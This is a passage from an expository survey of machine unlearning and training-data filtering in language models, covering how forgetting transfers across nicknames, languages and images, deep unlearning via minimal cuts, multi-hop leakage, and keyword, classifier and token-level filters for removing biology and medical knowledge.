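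A large drop in the probability of correct answers in a new format can come from general damage to the model rather than from forgetting that carried over. On Mistral, NPO cut the probability of correct spelled-out answers by 80% for the facts it was meant to remove, but also by 72% for facts the model should have kept, so most of the apparent success was general damage.

### Nicknames and descriptions

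The questions in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) leave out the name of the person they are about. Each question describes "the subject" by one fact and asks the model to choose another fact about the same person. For example, a question about the Hyperloop had an answer about Neuralink, linked by Elon Musk. Maharjan and Liu tried to make Qwen3-8B forget Musk, using 300 questions and answers about him. They tested it only on descriptions from which the original model had identified him and chosen the right answer.

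After NPO, the overlap score between the model's direct answers about Musk and the correct ones fell from 0.31 to 0.11. But the model still correctly answered 65% of the questions that didn't name him, and it wrote his name in its reasoning for 92% of them. Maharjan and Liu call this an "illusion of forgetting".

The forgetting was even less selective than these figures suggest. Accuracy on similar questions about people the model should have remembered fell from 100% to 76%, and the fall for Musk was only 11 points larger. On Llama 3 8B, the three methods tested left accuracy at 35% to 40% for Musk and 37% to 52% for the other people, so much of the forgetting was indiscriminate there too.

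Qwen3 seems to use a description to recover the name, then the name to recover the other fact. When Maharjan and Liu told it not to mention the name in its reasoning, its accuracy on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly fell to 63%, although the extra instruction may itself have impaired its answers. With less famous people, the unlearned model never wrote the name but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that gradient ascent affects proper nouns more than common nouns. This could explain the result, since a model may then lose a person's name before it loses their profession or illness.

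*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning in Llama 3.1 8B with questions that referred to a person only by an alias, such as a nickname. Before unlearning, these questions recovered information about the person 89% of the time. After unlearning with each of four existing methods, the rate was between 70% and 94%. Three of the methods also did little against direct requests for a profile of the person, so their failure was not specific to aliases. The fourth, ReGLU, lowered recovery through direct requests from 77% to 55%, but recovery through aliases rose slightly.

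### Other languages

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forgetting carries over between languages. The researchers used ten languages to teach Llama 3.1 8B facts about events after its release. They then applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time and asked about the facts in all ten. They paired each target with a similar topic that the model should remember, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, and asked the same kinds of questions about both.

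Shao and colleagues measured how closely the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the average score on the targets was 0.77. Afterwards, depending on the method, it was between 0.02 and 0.15 in the training language and between 0.04 and 0.16 in the other nine. They call the transfer incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages. However, a model that had never learned the targets scored 0.21, since wrong answers can share words with right ones. By that standard, the average model had forgotten enough in every language.

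Results vary widely between pairs of languages, which the averages don't show. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set, left a score of 0.52 on English questions after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.01 on Bengali questions after unlearning in English. A developer who handled a Bengali speaker's removal request only in Bengali could therefore leave much of the information available in English. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese removed the targets almost completely from every language, but gradient ascent in Arabic left an average score of 0.22 in the other nine languages.

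The same edits also damaged knowledge that was meant to be kept. After NPO, the score on neighbouring topics fell only slightly in the training language, from 0.76 to 0.74, but it fell to 0.39 in the others. This is probably because the retain set contained examples only in the training language, so the model was not trained to keep this knowledge in the others.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tried to make the model forget facts in one language and remember them in the other nine. They intended this as a stress test, since the information would still be in the model. Under every method, the score for the facts in the other languages fell from 0.81 to 0.18 or lower.

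A general ability test would have missed some of the damage. In the second experiment, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on a multilingual reading test only from 81% to 79%, but the score on neighbouring topics in the training language fell from 0.83 to 0.08.

Rewording the questions changed scores on the forgotten facts by less than four percentage points. This fits Ye and colleagues' explanation, because the training had made the answer less likely, and a reworded question has the same answer. But the model had learned these facts from a few short questions and answers. A fact learned from thousands of varied texts might be easier to elicit in another way.

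### Pictures instead of names

Some models accept pictures as well as text, so a user can ask about a person without naming or describing them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, chose 250 subjects, including people, landmarks and films, that their models recognised both by name and in pictures. They wrote two versions of each question. For example, one version might ask where Taylor Swift was born, and the other would show her photograph and ask where "the person in the image" was born. They used different pictures for unlearning and testing so that a model could not pass by forgetting a single photograph.

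These are the shares of correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B before and after NPO:

| Material used for unlearning | Asked by name | Asked with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 83% |
| Text | 50% | 71% |
| Pictures with text | 63% | 45% |

Unlearning from text had much less effect on questions with pictures. In one example, after gradient ascent on text, the model answered that it was not sure where Taylor Swift was born when the question named her. When shown her photograph, it answered "Reading, Pennsylvania", very close to the correct answer, West Reading.

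Unlearning from pictures carried over to questions with names better than the reverse. Liu and colleagues found this asymmetry with all four methods they tried, and also in a model with four times as many weights. Rewording the text questions recovered slightly more knowledge than it did in the language experiment. After unlearning from text, the model answered 56% of the reworded questions correctly, compared with 50% of the originals.

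The edit failed in two ways. The model still answered about 50% of the questions when the form stayed the same, so the edit was too weak on the material it covered. Changing the form raised this to 71%. Adding pictures to the forget set could reduce that rise, but it would not fix an edit that is too weak.

### Too narrow and too wide at once

Shao and colleagues checked one neighbouring topic for each target. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, instead measured accuracy at many distances from the target. They describe the damage with a curve:

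$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \text{ at distance } x}\big[\,U(\theta, c') - U(\theta', c')\,\big]$$

*U* is the share of questions about topic *c′* that a model answers correctly, θ is the original model and θ′ is the edited one. *R(x)* is therefore the average loss of accuracy on topics at distance *x* from the target. A developer wants a large loss close to the target and almost none further away, but the curve does not determine where the boundary should be.

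To build the test, Rinberg and colleagues extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions. For each topic, a program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles, and a language model wrote five multiple-choice questions from the facts in each article. This produced about 353,000 different questions. For influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include some on other flu viruses. Rhinovirus comes between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity between 250 and 500, and unrelated subjects such as lists of films after that.

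They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. Every method reduced accuracy most near the target and less farther away. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance under ELM, which trains the model to imitate a model without knowledge of the subject. It remained far below the original even on distant topics under gradient difference and TAR, the latter of which is designed to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge.

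Yet accuracy on the original WMDP questions fell much further than on new questions about closely related topics. The edits therefore left much of the dangerous knowledge in place, while also damaging knowledge of harmless biology around it. ELM and another method, RMU, each produced nearly the same curves on every model family tested, so the pattern seems to depend mainly on the method.

The size of the gap is uncertain. It shrinks when Rinberg and colleagues measure distance by the similarity of the articles instead of their rank. The new questions may also be easier, since a language model wrote them from Wikipedia while specialists wrote the WMDP questions. The correct answer is B or C for 82% of the new questions, and a model with no relevant knowledge could score 44% by always choosing C, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias does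 not affect their comparisons because every model answers the same questions, but an edited model may guess differently from the original.

They suggest that the methods suppress particular wording instead of the concept behind it. But the usual WMDP forget set consists of the papers that the test questions are based on, so the edits may instead have removed the facts in those papers more thoroughly than other facts about the same subjects.

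### Damage that does not follow social ties

If damage spreads to related subjects, removing one person's details might affect their colleagues most. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this using the energy company Enron's emails, which a US regulator had made public. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the emails and news articles, then tried 19 methods for removing private details such as email addresses.

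In one set of tests, the forget set contained only 20% of the private details. Before unlearning, the model answered 14.5% of direct questions with the correct detail. After gradient ascent, it did so for 0.5% of the details in the forget set and 0.4% of those outside it. Chen and colleagues wanted to remove all the private details, so the effect beyond the forget set was useful to them. It would be a problem for a developer who had to remove one person's address and keep everyone else's.

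They then looked for a pattern in what the model had forgotten outside the forget set. Closeness in the network of who emailed whom did not predict it (correlation about −0.05), and similarity between the model's internal states was a little better (at most 0.36). The best predictor was the overlap between two details' gradients, which Kim and colleagues had also used to explain unintended forgetting. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. Some correlation is unsurprising, because Kim and colleagues' approximation predicts it. The result for the email network is more informative, because it means a developer can't find the likely damage by listing a person's contacts.

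The format of the questions may explain why forgetting spread to unrelated people. Chen and colleagues used one template for every question, asking for a type of detail about a named person. Gradient ascent may have taught the model to stop answering questions of that kind, much as refusal training did. A further test supports this by showing that most of the details had stayed in the weights. After brief training on 50 examples, the model answered about 54% of questions correctly, both inside and outside the forget set. The original model reached 61% after similar training, and a model that had never seen the emails reached only 13%.

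RippleBench found that removal did do more damage to related topics, at least on average. The two results are compatible if articles about related viruses share vocabulary and so produce similar gradients, while two colleagues' email addresses may have nothing in common.

### How a model differs from a document with nicknames

The failures with aliases, languages and pictures resemble the clerk's failure to remove "Ruthie" along with "Ruth Hale". But once the clerk knows the nickname, a search can find every use of it in the newsletter, and deleting those doesn't change the other sentences.

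A model's weights contain no list of the forms in which it can recognise or express a fact, so a developer can only test one form after another. A model that fails to answer in English and Bengali may still answer in Thai, in a multiple-choice quiz or from a photograph. Even if it fails in all of these forms, the tests cover only the questions that someone thought to ask.

Unlearning also differs from redaction in a useful way, because it can suppress forms of a fact that the developer didn't find. Deleting "Ruth Hale" from a document never deletes "Ruthie", but unlearning a fact in English can suppress it in nine other languages without any examples in them. However, the developer can't choose where the effect stops.

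### Attempts to reach every form

The most direct remedy is to put more forms in the forget set. *From Domains to Instances* found that adding rewritten statements helped one unlearning method greatly and others very little. This remedy also can't cover forms the developer hasn't thought of.

Ye and colleagues instead tried to change how the model represents the person. Their method, Rank-One Concept Redirection, records the model's internal activity at the end of a name such as "Stephen King". The edit, which takes seconds, then changes one weight matrix so that this activity leads to the representation of someone else, such as Donald Trump. A mathematical constraint, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia entries, limits the effect on other inputs.

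On Llama 3, the edit's effect depended on the form of the question. It lowered the probability of correct answers by 71% for plain questions and 60% for fill-in-the-blank questions, with at most an 8% loss on knowledge the model should have kept. The reductions for multiple-choice and spelled-out answers were only 25% and 29%, though still larger than other methods achieved. The edit also starts from the person's name, so it may not work on a description or a photograph. A model that answers questions about King with facts about Trump gives users false information, as a document does when an editor replaces real details with invented ones.

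Mahmood and colleagues looked for a broader signature of the target person. They compared the model's activity on prompts about the target with its activity on prompts about other people, and suppressed activity in the direction of the average difference. They then trained the model to behave the same way permanently. Recovery through aliases fell from 89% to 22%, through descriptions from 70% to 21%, and through questions in other languages from 84% to 33%.

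The result did not hold for every model. After editing, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights rarely named the target but gave words associated with it about 11 times as much probability as before. The method also suppressed knowledge of related musicians that it should have preserved. Mahmood and colleagues therefore claim that they weakened the information, not that they deleted it.

Chen and colleagues tried to exploit the spread of forgetting by unlearning only the tenth of the private details whose gradients were closest to the average. After the brief retraining, the model gave the correct detail in 32% of questions, about the same as after gradient ascent on a random half of the details. But a developer who knows only some of the private details cannot calculate the average, which requires all of them. A second approach, which changed the model's internal states at several depths, reduced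 the figure to 30%. RMU reduced it to between 18% and 20% with a random fifth of the details, but the model's score on questions about the news fell from 27 to 8.

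## Can a removed fact be worked out from what was kept?

Besides asking for a removed fact through a nickname, translation or photograph, a user can ask for other facts and work out the missing one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, *deep unlearning*, under which a fact counts as removed only if nobody can derive it from the facts that remain. In the paper's example, a model has lost the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but a user can still infer it because the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband.

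### A family example

Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Ben is Ana's brother. The model still knows five other facts:

1. Ana's mother is Rosa.
2. Ana's father is Luis.
3. Ben's mother is Rosa.
4. Ben's father is Luis.
5. Ben is male.

If half-brothers count as brothers, facts 1, 3 and 5 imply the deleted fact through Rosa, and facts 2, 4 and 5 imply it through Luis. Each set is a *derivation path*. Either path is enough to work out the deleted fact, so the developer has to break both.

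| Facts deleted | Does this break both paths? | Harmless knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's mother | no, the path through Luis remains | who Ben's mother is |
| Ben's sex | yes | that Ben is a son and not a daughter |
| Ben's mother and father | yes | who Ben's parents are, and through them his grandparents |
| Ana's mother and father | yes | the same for Ana |
| Ana's mother and Ben's father | yes | one parent of each |

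Deleting Ben's sex would remove only one fact, but most users would still guess that Ben is Ana's brother. They can learn from the model that Ana and Ben have the same parents, and "Ben" is usually a man's name. If Ana wants to hide that she and Ben are related at all, the developer should state the target as "Ana and Ben are siblings", which deleting Ben's sex would do nothing to hide.

The cut in the last row can also fail, because whether a cut works depends on what other facts the model retains. If it retains the fact that Rosa and Luis are married, a user can guess that Luis's daughter and Rosa's son have the same parents.

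### Cutting every path at the least cost

In Wu and colleagues' notation, *K* is the set of facts that a model knows, *R* is a set of rules for drawing conclusions, and Ω(*K*, *R*) is everything that follows from those facts under those rules. An edit that removes the set *U* deeply unlearns the target *k* if:

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

If *c(t)* is the cost of losing the fact *t*, the developer has to find the cheapest set that breaks every path:

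$$\min_{U \subseteq K} \sum_{t \in U} c(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U \cap P \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every derivation path } P$$

The condition means that *U* contains at least one fact from each path. A direct statement of the target is a path by itself, so *U* always includes it. Suppose the target is that Ben is Ana's brother. If every other fact has a weight of 1, the lowest-weight way to hide the target is to also delete the fact that states Ben's sex. If that fact has a weight of 3, deleting two facts about parents instead gives a lower total.

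Database researchers have studied this kind of problem for more than 40 years, according to *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (Makhija and Gatterbauer). *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2002) gives the example of users who belong to groups that share files. Suppose Dana can open the payroll file through two groups. To block her access, an administrator has to remove either Dana or the file from each group. Removing Dana may also block her access to other files, while removing the file may block her colleagues' access to it.

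Buneman and colleagues measured the effect of removing a result in two ways, by the number of records deleted and by the number of other results lost. They proved that minimising either number can be NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Five facts have 32 possible combinations to check, but 50 have about a million billion.

### Who bears the cost

A program can find the least damaging set of facts to remove only after someone has decided how much each fact matters. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) describes a database with four facts: all European swans are white, the bird in a trap is a swan, it comes from Sweden, and Sweden is in Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of the four must be given up, but logic does not determine which. One option Gärdenfors discusses is to give up the least important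 belief, which requires a judgement about importance.

For Ana and Ben, that judgement also involves fairness. Ana asks for the removal, but deleting who Ben's parents are takes away information about Ben, who may want people to be able to find it. If the model loses who Ana's parents are instead, the missing information is about the person who made the request. Each option removes two facts, so the number of facts removed is no help in choosing between them.

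### How much one fact costs to remove

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules of family logic. They taught the facts to four models with up to 8 billion weights, then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. Removing one relationship so that it couldn't be worked out from the facts that remained could mean forgetting more than ten facts. For more than half of the facts, a search program found between 6 and 17 *minimal cuts*. A minimal cut is a set of facts that blocks every way of working out the target when all of them are removed, but fails if any one is kept.

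They scored each edit on recall, the share of the closest minimal cut that the model had forgotten, and accuracy, the share of facts outside that cut that it still knew. No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, where removing one relationship with at least 80% recall left the model with 77% of the other facts about these people. Gradient ascent could make a model forget only the target sentence without losing many other facts.

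Recall must be 100% to meet the definition, so even 80% is too low. If a model has forgotten only part of every minimal cut, at least one derivation path remains complete, and a user can still work out the target.

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested facts that models had learned in ordinary training. For each of two models, they chose 200 facts from YAGO, a public collection based largely on Wikipedia, and applied five unlearning methods. They asked the edited model about related facts, following chains of up to three steps. A second language model read the facts that the edited model still affirmed and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the deleted one. On 50 test cases, its ratings agreed closely with those of three doctoral students.

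In most set-ups, the measured forgetting was at least 20% lower when the judge received the related facts as well as the target. In one of the better results on Llama 3 8B, NPO lowered the rating by 69% for the target alone but by 59% with the related facts, and left 94% of answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Some of the largest percentage drops came from edits that had barely worked, such as a 74% fall in one score from 0.027 to 0.007.

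Many of these inferences were good guesses rather than proofs. One model seemed to have lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner, so the judge inferred the missing fact. A property company can hire many architects, but these links would still give someone looking for the answer a strong lead. Wei and colleagues count such leads because real facts often support each other without strict implication.

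### Deleting the supporting facts as well

If a model can infer the target fact from related facts, a developer can add those facts to the forget set. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried this with facts about Harry Potter characters. For instance, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that Arthur is the father of both.

The program searches the model for chains of facts that connect the two characters. It also looks for names that the model represents internally but leaves out of its answer. Another language model discards chains that don't support the target, and the program then finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal would break every remaining chain. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the program tends to remove the facts in which the model has the least confidence. With real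 people, this would probably favour keeping facts about celebrities over facts about obscure people, who may need the information just as much.

Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets for 100 targets per model. The table shows the results with gradient ascent:

| Model and forget set | Average weakening of derivation paths | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
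|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 79.9% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and all supporting facts | 96.3% | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets and cheapest cut | 92.6% | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets only | 55.2% | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and all supporting facts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, targets and cheapest cut | 69.0% | 90.5% | 69.8% |

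The model with the perfect forgetting score on Gemma no longer worked. The minimum cut avoided this problem but left many paths to the removed fact usable. NPO with a retain set on Qwen gave the best compromise. There, the cut raised the weakening from 55.5% to 88.3%, while the share of unchanged answers fell only from 94.8% to 89.1%.

A user needs only one open path to work out a removed fact, so an average over paths can hide failures. Qwen had about 32 verified paths per target. If a score of 92.6% meant that 92.6% of them were closed and the rest untouched, each target would still have about two open paths. The program also can't cut paths it doesn't find. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the novels found 2,794. As the number of targets on Qwen rose from 50 to 200, the average weakening fell from 99% to 73%.

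The reported losses also don't count the facts in the cut. Wu and colleagues exclude the closest minimal cut from their accuracy score, and Wang and colleagues exclude all supporting facts from their set of nearby facts. If a developer deleted the facts identifying both of Ben's parents as planned, neither score would record a loss, although users could no longer learn who his parents were. A low reported loss therefore shows that an edit was precise, but not that the cut was worth making.

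Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, unlearn related training examples instead of single facts. In their example, a company wants a model to forget that Acme plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million, but another document mentions that Acme's largest investment this year is worth about $850 million. Their program links training examples that share names, relationships, values or meaning, or that have similar gradients, and applies stronger unlearning to those more closely linked to the request.

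One attempt to remove complete answers about TOFU's invented authors used GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. It reduced the share of test prompts that produced something very close to the deleted answer from about 93% to 47%. The prompts included paraphrases and aliases as well as related facts, so not all of the remaining leakage came from inference. The model's answers about other facts were slightly better than when the forget set contained only the requested examples.

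Khan and colleagues define an ideal forget set as the requested examples plus every other example whose removal would noticeably reduce recovery of the target. Finding it exactly would require retraining the model once for each example. Even then, the definition could miss examples that provide duplicate support. If one document names Ben's mother and another names his father, removing either one alone might not reduce recovery, so both could be left out of the forget set even though together they reveal the answer.

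### Questions that take several steps

In another group of tests, the model has to do the reasoning. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) removed single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked *multi-hop* questions, which need several facts in sequence, such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" Here the removed fact is a step towards another answer, whereas in the family example it is the conclusion.

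One experiment used NPO with a retain set to try to remove 523 facts from Llama 3.1 8B. The correct answer remained the model's top choice for 67% of direct questions about those facts, down from 99%. For multi-hop questions that depended on them, the rate fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. It also fell by about three points for multi-hop questions about facts to be kept, so part of the drop was general damage. Without the retain set, NPO reduced correct answers to about 22% on both kinds of multi-hop question because the model had collapsed.

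Choi and colleagues propose splitting each question into steps and refusing to answer if the edited model is very uncertain about any of them. This form of suppression requires no further training, but the original model supplies the provisional answers, so the developer has to keep a model that still contains the facts meant to be removed.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of reasoning, including chains and elimination. An example of elimination is that if Ana's brother is either Ben or Carl, and he isn't Carl, he must be Ben. After gradient ascent, Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its original accuracy on direct questions and 17% on chains, but 67% on elimination. A test with only direct questions and chains would have made the edit look much more thorough. Elimination questions may also be easier to guess because they mention other candidates.

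Results varied widely between methods. One that changes how the model attends to important words raised accuracy on one type of reasoning by 55%. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model these facts, so the edit probably changed how it handled the questions. Another method removed 93% of the target knowledge in one comparison but halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. A model that can no longer reason will also fail multi-hop questions, so these tests need a separate check of reasoning ability.

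*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports a much better result on questions of up to three steps about facts from Wikidata, a public database. It scores forgetting from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model's answers have no words in common with the correct ones. On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.41 on multi-hop questions. The paper's own method scored 1.00, while the overlap score for facts to be kept fell only from 0.73 to 0.70. On questions that reversed the original fact, the forgetting score was lower, at 0.73.

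Their method trains the model to remember facts closely related to the target, which are sometimes the facts that Wang and colleagues would delete. The two approaches protect against different users. Someone who asks the edited model a multi-hop question may get a wrong answer, but someone who asks for Ana's parents and then Ben's can compare the answers without relying on the model's reasoning. The multi-hop scores don't measure this, because they count only the model's own answers. The facts to be kept in *GONE* are more than three steps from the target, so the test does not measure what happens to closer ones.

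### What users can find elsewhere

No developer can block every inference people can draw from public knowledge. Deleting the names of Ben's parents from a model does little if a local newspaper printed his birth announcement. Even without outside sources, the list of facts to delete can grow until little remains in the model. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test of scientific discovery that removes a result together with its "forget-closure": every statement and paraphrase of it, the intermediate results that imply it, and the chains of reasoning that lead back to it. Since a theorem follows from the axioms of its field, applying this definition literally would remove the axioms too.

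Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about how many steps to cover, or whether to remove some multi-hop knowledge at all, because facts are so interconnected. The mosaic argument for withholding documents has the same weakness.

A developer can avoid this by promising less. Wu and colleagues define removal relative to a fixed set of rules. Wei and colleagues define it relative to an adversary with a certain reasoning ability, *f*, and a threshold, γ:

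$$f(G, e) \le \gamma$$

Here *G* stands for the facts the edited model still holds, and *f* measures how strongly the adversary can infer the target *e* from them. For example, a developer could specify that nobody should be able to use only the model's answers and ordinary family rules to infer, in three steps or fewer, that Ben is Ana's brother. Someone else could then test whether the model meets this specification.

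The limits on facts and effort make the promise testable, but they also determine how much protection it offers. Wei and colleagues told their judge to use only the facts it was given, while a real user can search the web. With collections of 50 to 100 facts, human raters sometimes missed connections that the language model found, so a promise based on what a patient reader can work out alone may no longer hold once that reader has a good model to help.

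Outside knowledge also affects which facts are worth deleting. Suppose a model has learned from a leaked calendar that Ruth Hale visits a cancer ward every third Tuesday, and from public minutes that she misses council meetings on the same days. Deleting the absences would withhold useful information from voters, and anyone could still look it up in the minutes. Deleting the calendar entry blocks the inference about her health, because outsiders have no other source for the visits.

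This works less well for hazardous knowledge, such as formulas for toxic compounds that follow from school chemistry, because the supporting facts are in textbooks. Stopping a novice with one afternoon could require removing much less than stopping a trained chemist, but the developer would have to state that the novice was the person they meant to stop.

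## What happens when a training-data filter misses part of the target?

An edit to a trained model can leave the target knowledge in its weights. Filtering the training data avoids that failure, because a model can't learn from a document it isn't trained on. But filters miss some of their targets, just as programs that look for names in hospital notes miss some names. In a collection as large as the web, even a very accurate filter leaves thousands of target documents in place and deletes millions of harmless ones.

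### A keyword list, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens to test filtering. They wanted the models to lack the biology in the WMDP questions but otherwise be normal. They adopted WMDP's distinction between dangerous and ordinary science without defending it, so their experiment tests how well a filter finds a target someone else defined.

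The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model read 15,231 research papers from the WMDP forget set and picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "phage library" but also "bioinformatics". A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.

In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked which of the flagged documents were really on target. The experts' examples were almost all research papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other kinds of text. They also set a very low threshold, so the classifier rejected a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

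The keyword list flagged 8.42% of the documents for the main phase of training and 9.36% for a shorter final phase that contained more science. In the final phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even with both the list and the classifier used in both phases.

In tests on labelled documents, the keyword list alone had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a set of mostly biology papers and rewritten versions of them, and 44% once the set included web pages. O'Brien and colleagues say the classifier reduces false alarms but increases misses.

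The 98% probably overstates how much of the target the list catches. The only web pages the researchers labelled were ones the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Adding 1,027 of these target pages to the test raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, exactly as expected if the list caught every one. The test can't measure how many target pages on the web contain fewer than two of the terms, such as a forum post that explains a technique in everyday words.

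The table gives the models' scores after training. The first test is multiple choice. In the second, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Filter | Target biology, multiple choice | Target biology, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
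| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering barely reduced the models' general knowledge. On the second biology test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but on multiple choice they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They might have learned the remaining answers from documents the filter missed, worked them out from ordinary biology, or exploited patterns in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues had dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

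A failed side experiment makes the last explanation more plausible. The researchers rewrote the target papers to contain false biology and trained filtered models on them, expecting the scores to fall, but the scores often rose. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit the test. A score a few points above chance is therefore weak evidence that missed documents taught a model anything.

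A filter also can't control what users put in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Knowledge is generally harder to train back into a model after filtering than after unlearning, although Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the missing information causes this resistance.

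### Why most of the deleted documents are harmless

Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 0.1% of which contain the knowledge to be removed. The filter catches 98% of those documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | On target | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Removed | 980,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Left in | 20,000 | 989,010,000 |

The filter removes about 11 million documents, and only 9% of them were on target. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and π the share of documents on target, then:

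$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Precision is low because harmless documents outnumber target documents by 999 to one, so the filter deletes many harmless documents even at a low false-alarm rate. That rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the deleted documents to be targets.

A second stage that reviews only flagged documents can reduce the number of harmless documents deleted, but it can't recover target documents that the first stage missed. Suppose a classifier reviews the 11 million flagged documents, confirms 95% of the target ones and clears 90% of the harmless ones. The developer then deletes about 1.9 million documents, 48% of them on target. But the classifier also wrongly clears 49,000 target documents, so 69,000 remain instead of 20,000.

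The same arithmetic applies to *Deep Ignorance*. Its main training collection had 410 million documents, and the list flagged about 34.5 million. If 0.1% of the collection was on target, at most 1.2% of the flagged documents could have been on target. Measured precision was much higher in the test, at 44%, because more than a third of the test documents were on target. The filter's true precision on the web is unknown because nobody knows what share of web documents is on target.

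In the invented example, the developer loses only about 1% of the harmless text, but false alarms are concentrated near the boundary, so that 1% could include much of the ordinary virology. Judging from the published figures, O'Brien and colleagues' list flagged about half of the harmless documents in the test without web pages, where most of the harmless documents came from general biology.

### Filtering words instead of documents

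A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents also has trouble with documents that are only partly on target. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) show a passage about hydroponic farming that briefly mentions E. coli and salmonella. A document filter has to keep those words or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford therefore built a filter that removes single tokens, and tested it by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

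To get labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the training data.

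Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In the first, the model could read the tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder also replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With the second method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

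The ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because large changes in computing produce fairly small changes in a model's predictions. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance. The gap was clearer in written answers, where one filtered model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.941 compared with 0.894), but the two scores measure different things. A document classifier can correctly label the farming article as non-medical and still let its medical words through.

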